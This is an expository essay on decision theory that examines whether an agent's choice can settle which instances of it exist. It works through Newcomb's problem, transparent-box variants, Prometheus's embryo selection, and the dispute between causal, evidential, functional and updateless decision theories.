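# Can an agent's choice determine which instances of it exist?

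## The problem and the theories that answer it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options when it is uncertain of their outcomes. Its textbook problems take the agent's existence for granted. In a smaller family of problems, a parent, a creator or a machine brings the agent into existence only on the expectation that the agent will choose in a certain way. The agent later faces that choice. Does the choice then have any bearing on whether the agent exists, or on how many copies of it there are?

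A simple example comes from *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), an essay by HonoreDB on the discussion site LessWrong. Omega, a wise and trustworthy being, shows a person two boxes and announces that each contains $100. The person may take both boxes or only Box B and keeps the money in whatever they take. The choice has no other consequences. Omega then explains that a god called Prometheus created this person. Prometheus had a large set of blueprints for human embryos and made only those he expected to grow into someone who would take just Box B in this very situation. He filed the rest away unused. His foresight was very strong, though not perfect.

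Taking both boxes yields $200 and taking one yields $100, so taking both is better if only the money matters. But nearly everyone who faces the boxes is there because Prometheus expected them to leave $100 behind. Whether this gives them a reason to do so depends on how one understands choice, which decision theorists have debated for decades through an older puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only Box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in Box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose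 that she has been right 99% of the time. The calculations below use that figure and treat dollars as utility.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states some conditions that other writers tend to leave out. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the predictor has filled them. The agent then has ample time to think, and is free to reach a different conclusion from the one it arrived with.

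Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the right act is the one that would be the best news, given everything the agent knows. For each act A the agent takes the probability of every state of the world S *conditional on* A, multiplies it by the utility of that act in that state, and adds up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

If an agent one-boxes, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently by mistake, since they give the correct figure for the same sum two pages later.) Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent therefore takes one box, as long as it did not start out certain of what it would do.

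Causal decision theory (CDT) directs attention to effects. The right act is the one with the best expected causal effects, and the probabilities in the sum are therefore probabilities of things as they stand, whatever the agent does. In the version by the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out beside several others, the formula is

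EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its act. In Newcomb's problem the act has no effect on the contents of Box B. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The second is larger by $1,000 for every value of p, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. It does so even if it is quite sure that the predictor saw this coming.

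The two formulas differ only in whether the probabilities change with the act. The encyclopedia entry describes the philosophical difference as one between efficacy (bringing about a good result) and auspiciousness (producing a sign of one). Both camps agree that one-boxers mostly leave with $1 million and two-boxers with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that this is no reason to become irrational once the boxes are already full or empty. Neal counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

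### Both boxes transparent

A small change to the puzzle brings it much closer to Prometheus. In a version that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, Box B is also transparent, so the agent sees what is inside before choosing. The predictor now fills Box B if she expects the agent to leave Box A behind *upon seeing that both boxes are full*. What should the agent do when it can see the million?

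CDT still recommends taking both boxes, for the same reason as before, and EDT now recommends it too. The agent has seen the money, so its probability that Box B is full is 1, and its choice can give it no further evidence about that. Taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, compared with $1,000,000 for taking only Box B. But a predictor can follow this reasoning too, so agents that use either theory will nearly always find Box B empty.

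One-boxing in the original problem and one-boxing with open boxes are separate positions. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that when he taught the puzzle to undergraduates, many of the one-boxers came to agree, after discussion, that their reasoning also held for the open-box version. Few of them, then, were evidential decision theorists. They one-boxed because they thought a commitment to one-boxing makes the million likely to be there. Schwarz grants that an agent who knows of the problem in advance and can bind itself before the prediction should do so, but he denies that this makes one-boxing a rational *decision* for an agent who is deciding now.

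In the transparent version, the agent knows before choosing that it has the million, just as the person in the Prometheus case knows before choosing that he or she exists. HonoreDB draws this parallel under the heading "Transparent Newcomb with your existence at stake". Parfit's hitchhiker, a better-known case, is halfway between the two. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the same problem as transparent Newcomb, with rescue replacing the million and the $1,000 payment replacing Box A. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the stories are told.

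### Instances and algorithms

To go further, we have to say what the predictor, or Prometheus, predicts. Consider two prisoners in separate rooms who reason identically and know it. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a version with two identical deterministic agents. Neither agent's action causally affects the other's, but it is logically impossible for one to cooperate while the other defects.

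The rooms contain two *instances* and one *algorithm*. An instance is one physical or simulated occurrence of an agent at a particular place and time. An algorithm is the abstract procedure that turns a described situation into a choice, and any number of instances may run it. The distinction can matter even when a predictor does not contain a full copy of the agent. If she has an accurate model of how the agent decides, she has in effect already run the algorithm in her head or on scratch paper.

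In *Notes on can you control the past*, Nate Soares distinguishes between himself, a person who has felt the wind on his face, and the algorithm he uses on a simple problem such as choosing boxes. He has no instance in the past, but the algorithm may well have one if somebody worked out beforehand what he would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares built functional decision theory (FDT) on this distinction. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or models that algorithm. Formally, the agent's model of the world includes physical facts and a variable for its decision function's output on the current inputs. The agent sets that variable to each possible act in turn, traces what else would change, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. A CDT agent intervenes on its model in the same way, but on the variable for its physical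 act. Borrowing philosophers' terms, Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT intervenes on the token and FDT on the type.

The things that change along with the output are those that *subjunctively depend* on the algorithm. Two systems are subjunctively dependent when both would behave differently if the same algorithm had a different output. The standard example is a pair of pocket calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, each computing 6288 + 1048. Each display is good evidence about the other, even though no signal passes between them, because both show the correct sum, 7336. Causal dependence is a special case. A scribe who copies down the Paris display depends on it both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else had it shown something else. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, is not subjunctive dependence, because the one in Tokyo would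 still be pink if the one in Paris were green.

In the standard Newcomb problem, FDT and EDT give the same expected values, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so both agents take one box. The smoking lesion problem shows that their reasons differ. In it, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99% of the time, while smoking itself is harmless and people without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. On the usual reading, the EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. The FDT agent smokes, as the CDT agent does, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and would be the same whatever the algorithm's output. The problem therefore separates correlation from subjunctive dependence, although Yudkowsky and Soares think it is badly confused because it requires the agent to be ignorant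 of its own desires.

When both boxes are transparent and full, the FDT agent still takes only Box B, unlike CDT and EDT agents. It uses what it sees only to identify which output is in question, namely the one its algorithm returns on seeing a full box, and does not treat the million as fixed. It then imagines that output being "two boxes", in which case the predictor has anticipated this and Box B is almost certainly empty. *On Functional Decision Theory*, an essay by Schwarz, makes the obvious objection that a person looking at two full boxes is guaranteed $1,000 more by taking both. Another worry, a technical one, is that an algorithm returns its output by logical necessity, so imagining a different output means reasoning about a *counterpossible*, the supposition that something logically impossible is true. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account of such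 reasoning is FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

### Acts and policies

The fourth theory treats the choice as a planning problem. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program with source code S that receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. He views the universe as a larger program that calls S. Returning Y instead of Z changes what happens wherever S is called with input X, and also wherever a different subroutine is logically equivalent to S. The program should return whatever makes the universe's whole run best by the program's own preferences. It never discards the possibilities that its input seems to rule out, which is why Dai's proposal was later named *updateless* decision theory (UDT).

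In its settled form UDT is a theory about policies. An act is a single thing done on a single occasion, whereas a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might observe. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, lays out the procedure. Before looking at any input, the algorithm goes through every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and works out

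EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over the ways the world might go and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the algorithm implements f. It picks the mapping with the highest score. When the input X arrives, it returns whatever that mapping assigns to X. The score is the policy's *ex ante value*, its expected value as judged before the agent learns anything at all, including that it exists.

The transparent Newcomb problem has two possible observations and two acts, hence four policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, their values are these:

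| If Box B is full | If Box B is empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| take one box | take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| take one box | take one box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| take both | take one box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The UDT agent adopts the policy in the top row. If it then finds a million dollars in front of it, it leaves the $1,000 behind, because the policy requires it. In the standard problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so a policy is a single act, and the UDT agent takes one box for $990,000.

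Dai's first formulation had the program pick the best output for only the input it had received, which turned out to be a mistake. *Updateless Decision Theory*, the LessWrong wiki's entry, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that settles each answer separately may take $10 if it expects its counterpart to do the same, whereas an agent that chooses the whole policy at once takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

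The idea does not need a predictor either. In a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states how likely he thinks a high card is. The higher his estimate, the more she loses. When she holds a low card, her best move is to show it, because she then loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer a high card whenever she shows nothing, and her expected loss is 50 cents a game, against 25 cents if she never shows her card. A UDT agent hides even a low card, because that policy reduces its losses in the games where it draws a high one.

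FDT and UDT are close relatives, and some writers hardly separate them. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their preferred form of FDT also ranges over policies. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, the remaining difference is in how the agent works out what would follow from its choice. FDT has an analogue of causal graphs, while Dai wanted something closer to the conditional probabilities of EDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. It adds that, to act as it would ideally have committed itself to act, an agent must both evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what it has observed. An agent that compares the four policies in the table while taking the full box as given will choose to take both boxes.

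### What control over existence can mean

Much of the disagreement about Prometheus comes from conflating different meanings of "controlling whether one exists". The plainest meaning is ordinary causal influence, as when a woman decides to have a child or a program creates a second instance of itself by copying itself to another machine. Nobody disputes that choices can determine in this way which instances exist, and CDT handles such choices without difficulty. This influence runs only forward in time. One commenter on HonoreDB's essay points out that whether a person's genes are passed on after them is linked to whether they reproduce, but whether those genes were passed on before them is not. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that an FDT agent who understands physics will deny that any signal travels from its choice back to the prediction.

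A choice may also be *evidence* about who exists. Someone who learned from Prometheus's files that a certain blueprint would grow into a one-boxer would have good reason to think that Prometheus had used it. CDT's defenders accept such correlations but deny that they are reasons to act. The person facing the boxes also has much better evidence of their own existence than any choice could supply.

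The remaining possibility is subjunctive dependence. Prometheus selected embryos by predicting what each would grow up to do. If he did so by modelling the procedure that the person now uses to choose, then a different output from that procedure would have meant a different verdict on the person's blueprint. This dependence is neither a causal effect of the choice nor mere evidence about the past, and the parties disagree about whether it counts as control.

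The theories give three main answers. The first is that the agent is the algorithm, and it settles which of its instances exist by settling what the algorithm returns. The second is that the agent is the instance standing in front of the boxes, which already exists, and no choice it makes can change that. The third is that the agent cannot tell whether it is that instance or an earlier one inside the predictor's model. If it is the earlier one, its choice helps, in the ordinary causal way, to bring about what comes after.

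## The view that the agent is the algorithm

### Writing on a distant whiteboard

The idea that an agent is an algorithm is easiest to understand in a case where nobody's existence is in doubt. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of it, move the copy far away, and give both systems the same inputs: a simulated room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each system can either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself, so the payoffs are the same as for the two prisoners described earlier. The systems are so far apart that no signal, even at the speed of light, could carry one's choice to the other before both had chosen.

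Anything one twin writes on its whiteboard also appears on the other's. Carlsmith imagines a reward of ten million dollars for making the two boards differ. The twins still fail, because whenever one thinks of a trick, the other thinks of the same one at the same point in its reasoning. Tossing a coin does not help, since a simulated coin with the same inputs lands the same way in both rooms. Carlsmith concludes that each twin can "control" what happens in the other's room without causing any of it, which he finds extremely weird.

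A CDT agent defects against its copy. If it starts out 99% confident that the copy will defect, it values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But an agent that understands its situation should expect $1,000,000 if it cooperates, and Carlsmith objects to comparing acts by amounts that nobody should expect to receive. He adds that two-boxing is usually defended on the grounds that the predictor rewards irrational people, and this case has no such predictor. His argument for cooperating is just as good after the copying as before, so it doesn't depend on the agent having committed to cooperate in advance.

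Carlsmith distinguishes *controlling* the past from *changing* it, which is impossible. Suppose an agent is copied on Monday and makes a choice on Friday. On Monday there is already a fact about what the agent's state will lead to, given Friday's inputs, and nothing the agent does on Friday alters that fact. The agent still chooses freely if compatibilism is true, meaning that a choice can be free even though the past and the laws of nature determine it. Whatever the agent chooses is what Monday's state was always going to produce, which it could confirm by running an untouched backup from Monday. Carlsmith points out that an agent in a deterministic world cannot change the future either, in the sense of making it first one thing and then another, and few people conclude that choosing is pointless.

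Gary Drescher had reached a similar position years before. His *Good and Real* (2006) contains the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and he explained the reasoning behind it in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He defines a property P that the state of the whole universe has at a given moment if the laws of physics lead from that state to Drescher's right hand being raised exactly a billion years later. If he wants the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he need only raise his hand. He neither changes nor causes that past state, but he claims to have exactly as much choice about it as about raising his hand, which is equally unalterable in a deterministic universe.

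Drescher can say this because he takes choice to be a kind of computation. A machine works out what would be true if it took each available action, and selects the action with the most desirable result. On his view, the machine still chooses even though earlier conditions determine its answer, just as a computer still adds up a list of numbers even though earlier conditions determine the sum.

The twin case still poses a difficulty. If the program in fact defects, mutual cooperation is just as impossible as one twin cooperating while the other defects, so why should the agent consider the first and dismiss the second? The natural answer is that the agent does not yet know its own output, and that varying the output while keeping the two programs identical is the sensible way to compare its options. But this answer is a proposal about how to reason with counterpossibles. Drescher admits he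 has no full theory of what he calls the "would be-if" relation, and offers his cases as a guide to the answers a successful theory ought to give.

Carlsmith's other support for control is a thought experiment, also from Drescher, in which the agent practises Newcomb's problem with play money. It feints towards one box, lunges for the second and makes up elaborate reasons, but the predictor is right every time. Before long the agent feels it can decide what the opaque box contains. Carlsmith grants that this feeling depends on how much the predictor can foresee. Two copies with slightly different psychologies would soon start to behave differently while experimenting. They might still choose alike when the money was real, and he thinks they should then cooperate.

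### When the choice bears on who is there

Both twins exist whatever they write, so each can still think of itself as one body with an odd influence over another. Vladimir Nesov, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong's debates on decision theory, argued in reply to Carlsmith's essay that this way of thinking fails once the choice also affects which instances exist.

Nesov starts from the idea that an agent's policy fixes how each of its instances acts. In general, the policy also fixes which instances exist, because a creator may respond to a prediction of it. Choosing a policy means comparing several, and under some of them a given instance never exists. Nesov does not say so, but the argument also seems to require that whatever does the controlling exist under every option being compared. A single instance may be missing under some options, and the group of all instances, each controlling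 the others, changes membership from one option to the next. But the algorithm returns some output under every option, so Nesov prefers to think of the agent as the algorithm, with the instances as channels for it.

His example has five distant rooms, numbered 1 to 5 on the outside, where the occupants cannot see. Every occupant is a copy of the same agent and receives the same inputs, so each writes the same integer *k* on a blackboard, down to the shape of the digits. Room *n* has an occupant only if *k* differs from *n* by at most 1.

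Nesov attaches no payoffs to the numbers, but adding one makes it easier to see how an occupant can go wrong. Suppose a charity receives *k* dollars for every blackboard with *k* on it, where *k* can be anything from 0 to 7, and the agent wants the charity to get as much as possible. Suppose also that the agent has been inclined to write 3 and has worked out that rooms 2, 3 and 4 therefore have occupants. If it treats the set of occupied rooms as fixed while it considers other numbers, it will expect the totals in the last column.

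| *k* | Rooms with an occupant | What the charity receives | What the occupant expects with rooms 2, 3 and 4 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | 1, 2 | $2 | $3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | $6 | $6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | $9 | $9 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | $12 | $12 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | $10 | $15 |
| 6 | 5 | $6 | $18 |
| 7 | none | $0 | $21 |

The best number is 4. The mistaken occupant favours 7, because three blackboards showing 7 would bring in $21. But if the algorithm returns 7, every room is empty and the charity gets nothing. This occupant already accepts everything in the twin case, since it knows that all the copies write the same number and takes this into account. Its only mistake is to assume that the same copies will be there whichever number the algorithm returns.

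The row for 4 also shows why it is awkward to treat one occupant as being in control. Although the totals in that row agree, the rooms differ. An occupant of room 2 may consider writing 4, and may be right that it is the best answer. But they cannot carry out that plan, because if the algorithm returns 4, room 2 is empty and room 5 is occupied instead.

If the numbers were on the inside walls, the agent would do even better by choosing a whole policy, such as writing one more than the number it sees. Each integer would then differ from its room's number by exactly 1, all five rooms would have occupants, and the charity would receive 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = $20.

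Nesov applies the same thought to the original Newcomb's problem, with an agent who might be inside the box with the million dollars. If that agent two-boxes, it has never existed. On the natural reading, the predictor puts an instance of the agent into Box B with the money only if she expects one-boxing. The usual argument for two-boxing assumes that the contents of Box B are fixed. An instance inside the box is part of those contents, so if it uses this argument, it assumes that its own existence is fixed. Nesov gives a similar case in which a grandfather will have children only if his grandchildren one-box.

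This argument mainly establishes that if a policy helps determine which instances exist, then no single instance is a good candidate for the thing that chooses the policy. A reader who denies that condition need not accept the conclusion. Such a reader will say that nobody standing in a room has the option of emptying it, and will strike out every row of the table that conflicts with who is actually there. Nesov illustrates the dependence with cases but does not argue for it separately. He states the conclusion modestly, as something that "motivates thinking of the agent as the algorithm".

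### The universe as a program

Yudkowsky and Soares name Drescher's book and Wei Dai's 2009 essay *Towards a New Decision Theory* as forerunners of FDT. Dai's essay makes Nesov's conclusion look less strange, because Dai treats the agent as the program S from the start and never places it in a body.

Dai includes, among the routines whose results vary with S, some that match only part of its output or match it only for some inputs. A predictor who correctly foresees a single choice without running S can be one of these routines. Dai gives S a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out such connections by forming beliefs about what would follow from each output. He admits that nobody knows how to build one, because reasoning under logical uncertainty is an open problem.

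Dai's main example, counterfactual mugging, shows how an output can matter even where no instance produces it. An AI has $100, and Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks for the $100. On tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have handed over the money on heads. In Dai's program for this problem, the tails part never runs S on the input "heads". It runs only a prediction routine that refers to S. The AI that sees heads may know that it will get nothing back, but its answer also affects the tails part. If Omega predicts perfectly, the policy of paying leaves the AI with an average of (0 + $10,100) / 2 = $5,050, against $100 for refusing, so S pays.

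Prometheus fits the same format. An early line of the program predicts what S would return when offered the two boxes. A later block contains the person facing the boxes, and it runs only if the prediction was "take Box B". Whether the block runs is therefore another fact about the universe that S's output affects, like the balance in Dai's example, and S can affect it without being inside the block. McAllister notes that once a UDT algorithm has found the best mapping, it only needs to remember that mapping. An instance that receives an input then looks up the answer, which fits Nesov's description of instances as channels.

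One might try to get the same results without an abstract algorithm by having the agent choose its physical makeup. *Decision theory*, a LessWrong essay about what an agent's "could" and "would" refer to, describes both kinds of agent. The agent that chooses its physical makeup reasons that if its makeup led it to one-box, that makeup would have caused Omega, who scanned its brain, to put the million in the box. The other agent considers different outputs of a "Platonic" mathematical computation, much as an FDT agent does. The physical approach works only if there is something to scan. Nobody can scan the brain of a person Prometheus has not yet made, but Prometheus can still work out what the computation would return.

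### What "you" refers to

The idea that algorithms control the universe from no particular place can sound more mysterious than the puzzle it was meant to solve. Nate Soares tries to remove the mystery in his 2022 notes on Carlsmith's essay. He traces Carlsmith's sense of magic to the assumption that "you" refers to a single body. Soares uses the word for all instances that have made the same observations. If two identical copies are in identical rooms, someone who knows all the physical facts has nothing left to learn about which of them is "you". When "you" write on a whiteboard, both bodies write, and no influence has to travel between them.

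He compares this with a quantum coin hidden under one's hand. He assumes a view of quantum mechanics on which a person who looks at the coin becomes two people, one who has seen heads and one who has seen tails. Before looking, the person cannot sensibly ask which of the two they already are. Soares thinks this is so even if the coin is heavily biased towards heads, because the bias measures how much of the person will go on to see heads and does not make either successor the real one. He extends this to ordinary copies as one of his more confident guesses about such matters.

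On his account, causation never runs backwards in time, so an instance affects only what comes after it. But if an algorithm has instances at different times, it can control what happens between them through the earlier instance. It cannot control anything that precedes its earliest instance.

This view gives a rather deflationary answer to the question about existence. Suppose Prometheus worked out how a person would choose by going through the person's reasoning. Soares would count this as an earlier instance of the algorithm. Prometheus then either filed the blueprint away or used it, in which case the person grew up later. Each cause comes before its effect. The same reading removes an oddity from the five rooms, where it is hard to see who wrote the 7 if every room is empty. Nesov does not explain how the rooms get their occupants, but whoever arranges it must find out *k* first. If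 every room is empty, the algorithm returned 7 only in that calculation.

Because Soares distinguishes himself from his decision algorithm, he does not say that *he* controls such things. In his comparison, one person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and places a bet based on the answer. Later, someone else uses another calculator to find out whether 1331 is prime, a longer calculation that includes the same step. It would be odd to say that the longer calculation caused the bet. Soares regards himself as the longer calculation. By the same reasoning, the person facing Prometheus's boxes did not settle whether he or she would exist; a smaller computation, which the person also contains, did.

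Carlsmith replied that this would probably still feel magical to him, because he identifies with his whole self. If a squid-like person ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, he would still feel that "I" was controlling "something else". Soares answered with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. Two players who recognise the game may do the same short calculation and reach the same conclusion. In his view, neither player controls the other, and the calculation determines what both do. As a test, he suggested asking the players to make a drawing that would amuse a child, with a bonus if the two drawings match. The drawings would probably differ, because each depends on many details of the person making it that the other player does not share.

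Little disagreement remained after this exchange. Carlsmith called Soares's way of speaking coherent, expected any further argument to be about how best to talk, and said he was not strongly attached to either usage. Soares allowed that the matter might come down to the definition of "you", although he would still defend his definition as the best way to keep the English word usable in cases with several instances. He also conceded that, for people who have not settled on a decision theory, it is nearly as accurate to say that they determine their algorithm's output as to say that the algorithm determines them, because much more of their character enters into their choice.

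The issue between these two is verbal because they act alike. Both cooperate with a twin and take one box. Their difference with CDT is not verbal in the same way, since the CDT agent defects against its twin and gets $1,000. Carlsmith thinks much of the argument over whether to call one-boxing "rational" is about words, though he feels this less in the twin case, where defecting seems plainly crazy to him. He also notes that an agent could do most of the same things without any talk of strange control, by following the policies it would have wanted to commit to.

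### Whether the identification is necessary

One can go further than Carlsmith and ask whether the agent needs to think of itself as an algorithm to act as Nesov and Soares recommend. Drescher raised this in LessWrong comments on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's predecessor to FDT, where he described two ways of stating the theory. In the standard one, the agent regards itself as an abstract computation with several physical instances and asks what this computation causes. In the other, the agent regards itself as one of those instances and asks what would be true if it acted in a certain way, with the other instances varying along with it. Drescher thought the two were equivalent and recommended the same acts, unless he had made an error.

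Drescher preferred the second for some purposes. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky, he thought that a shared computation would lead both of them to cooperate. But each wanted points for himself, and the shared computation included neither preference because it was too abstract to specify whose points were whose. Drescher was therefore reluctant to say that he was that computation. He preferred to reason as himself and conclude that if he cooperated, Yudkowsky would too.

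Nesov's argument challenges this second formulation. Drescher's reasoning starts from an act by a particular physical agent, and in the five rooms that agent may be absent if the algorithm returns that act. The occupant of room 2 would have to say, "If I were to write 4, I would not be here to write it." This sentence is peculiar, but Drescher accepts a very similar one. In his talk, he says that if he were to take both transparent boxes, the million in front of him would not be there, even though it is there and cannot change. Someone who can accept that about the money can presumably accept it about themselves. Nesov's cases therefore give a reason to describe what chooses as the algorithm, since this avoids such sentences, but they do not show that an agent who thinks of itself as an instance must choose differently.

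Drescher had a more serious doubt, which applies to both formulations. In one of Dai's programs, the programmer chooses to use the same symbol, S, for the agent and for whatever the predictor examines. Drescher rewrote the program for the transparent boxes so that the predictor examines a separate constant, S1, which happens to equal S. The AI's reasoning then favours two-boxing, because imagining a different output from S leaves S1 unchanged. This is what a causal decision theorist believes about the case. Drescher thought that Dai's version was right and his own was wrong, but he wanted to know why. If the only reason for using a single symbol is that it gives the desired answer, the theory assumes the dependence it was supposed to demonstrate.

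The twins are the best case for the view in this respect, since their programs are identical by construction and nobody has to decide whether to treat them as one. In the Prometheus case, that decision depends on how Prometheus made his predictions. If he ran a detailed simulation of each future adult, using a single symbol for the simulation and the adult seems as natural as it does for the twins. If he only noticed that embryos with a certain gene tend to become adults who leave the second box alone, there may be no second run of the algorithm for the symbol to represent, and how finely one specifies the algorithm also matters.

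## The view that the agent's existence is already settled

Suppose Prometheus did run a detailed simulation of each future adult, so that it seems natural to use a single symbol for the simulation and the person. Many people would still take both boxes. They can accept everything said so far about algorithms and instances and still point out that the person facing the boxes already exists, so by also taking Box A that person gains $100 and loses nothing.

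### What is no longer open

Let V be the dollar value the person places on existing, excluding the money in the boxes. Every hypothesis about the past that fits what the person knows includes their creation, and nothing they do now affects the past. They will therefore end up with V + $100 if they take one box and V + $200 if they take both, so a CDT agent takes both.

EDT gives the same answer, for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes when they are transparent. In the Prometheus case, the person's own existence plays the role of the full box. Its probability is 1 before the choice and stays 1 whatever they choose, so the choice is evidence only about Prometheus. Several readers of *You're in Newcomb's Box* replied to HonoreDB that someone who takes both boxes merely finds out that Prometheus misjudged their blueprint.

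One of these readers compared Prometheus's selection to a filter. The thought "I should one-box or I won't get to exist" could help only someone who has not yet passed through it, but embryos cannot think, so anyone able to consider the problem has already passed. Another reader then asked what would change if Omega had filled the transparent boxes before the player was born. Nobody could deliberate before the prediction in that version either, yet a person who leaves the $1,000 behind in the usual version would be unlikely to change their mind on learning that the boxes were filled before their birth. So the fact that embryos cannot deliberate does not by itself make a choice with existence at stake different from one with money at stake, though it does mean that nobody can decide to one-box before the prediction.

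Schwarz's 2018 essay, *On Functional Decision Theory*, gives a more general argument. Suppose a blackmailer has found out about an indiscretion that would ruin you and will keep quiet if you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not help your reputation. FDT favours refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." An agent cannot choose whether to be in a situation it is already in. By the same reasoning, the person facing Prometheus's boxes cannot choose whether to have been created by Prometheus, only how much money to leave with.

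Schwarz admits that this is not much of an objection, since he and the defenders of FDT each find the other's verdict irrational and neither can prove the point from neutral premises. The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tries to supply such a premise, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this. The person facing the boxes knows that taking both yields $200 rather than $100, so the principle favours taking both. But it measures each act's yield from the agent's present situation. FDT's defenders dispute that acts should be judged this way, so the principle makes the two-boxer's view clear but gives them little reason to share it.

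### The best act and the best agent

Both sides agree that Prometheus is far more likely to use a one-boxer's blueprint. FDT's critics reply that this doesn't settle which act is best. They argue that it may be good to be a one-boxer, or to build one, even though the best act for anyone already facing the boxes is to take both.

Schwarz imagines an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime. The engineer has to consider which problems the agent is likely to face, and will prefer an agent that blackmailers leave alone. FDT is one way to get such an agent, but Schwarz would instead build a CDT agent with different desires. It would care about other people and be so proud that it would rather ruin both itself and a blackmailer than pay. It would refuse to pay because refusing best satisfies those desires. He thinks this agent would do well in a world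 like ours. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he expects that situation almost never to arise.

MacAskill borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In chess, whoever checkmates first wins, but a player does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing out the queen too early, than by consulting only that standard. Similarly, a utilitarian may hold that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing, yet advise people to be kind and almost never lie, rather than calculate each time. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be criteria for judging acts. He thinks the usual argument for FDT, that its followers get more utility, supports it as a decision procedure, and he finds it odd to treat it as a rival to CDT and EDT. He adds that the best procedure for a real person would resemble none of these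 theories, since no human brain could carry out their calculations at every moment.

MacAskill prefers what he calls *global* CDT, which judges acts, dispositions, rules and everything else by their own effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance if other people can recognize cooperators. MacAskill does not discuss Prometheus, but his theory implies that taking both boxes is the right act. It also implies that having grown from an embryo that would become a one-boxer is good, because this helped cause Prometheus to use the blueprint. It would be best to lose the one-boxing disposition just before choosing.

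The blogger omnizoid states the view more bluntly in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of a long exchange with Heighn, a defender of FDT. Omnizoid grants that one-boxers do better on average but thinks this is irrelevant, because "Decision theories are not about what kind of agent you want to be." In omnizoid's view, once a person exists, it makes no difference to them what percentage of similar agents exist. One reader replied that omnizoid should stop using the word "rational" and say what the agent is trying to achieve. The reader thought FDT was clearly better if it makes people better off and CDT only lets them write in their diaries how rational they are.

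Yudkowsky and Soares hold much the same view. They ask the reader to imagine a beloved daughter who is about to adopt a decision theory. They argue that everyone should be glad to hear she has chosen FDT, because its followers get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if parents had reason to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill answers that what he would want for his daughter depends on the world she lives in. If she faced boxes whose contents he knew and she did not, he would hope she followed CDT.

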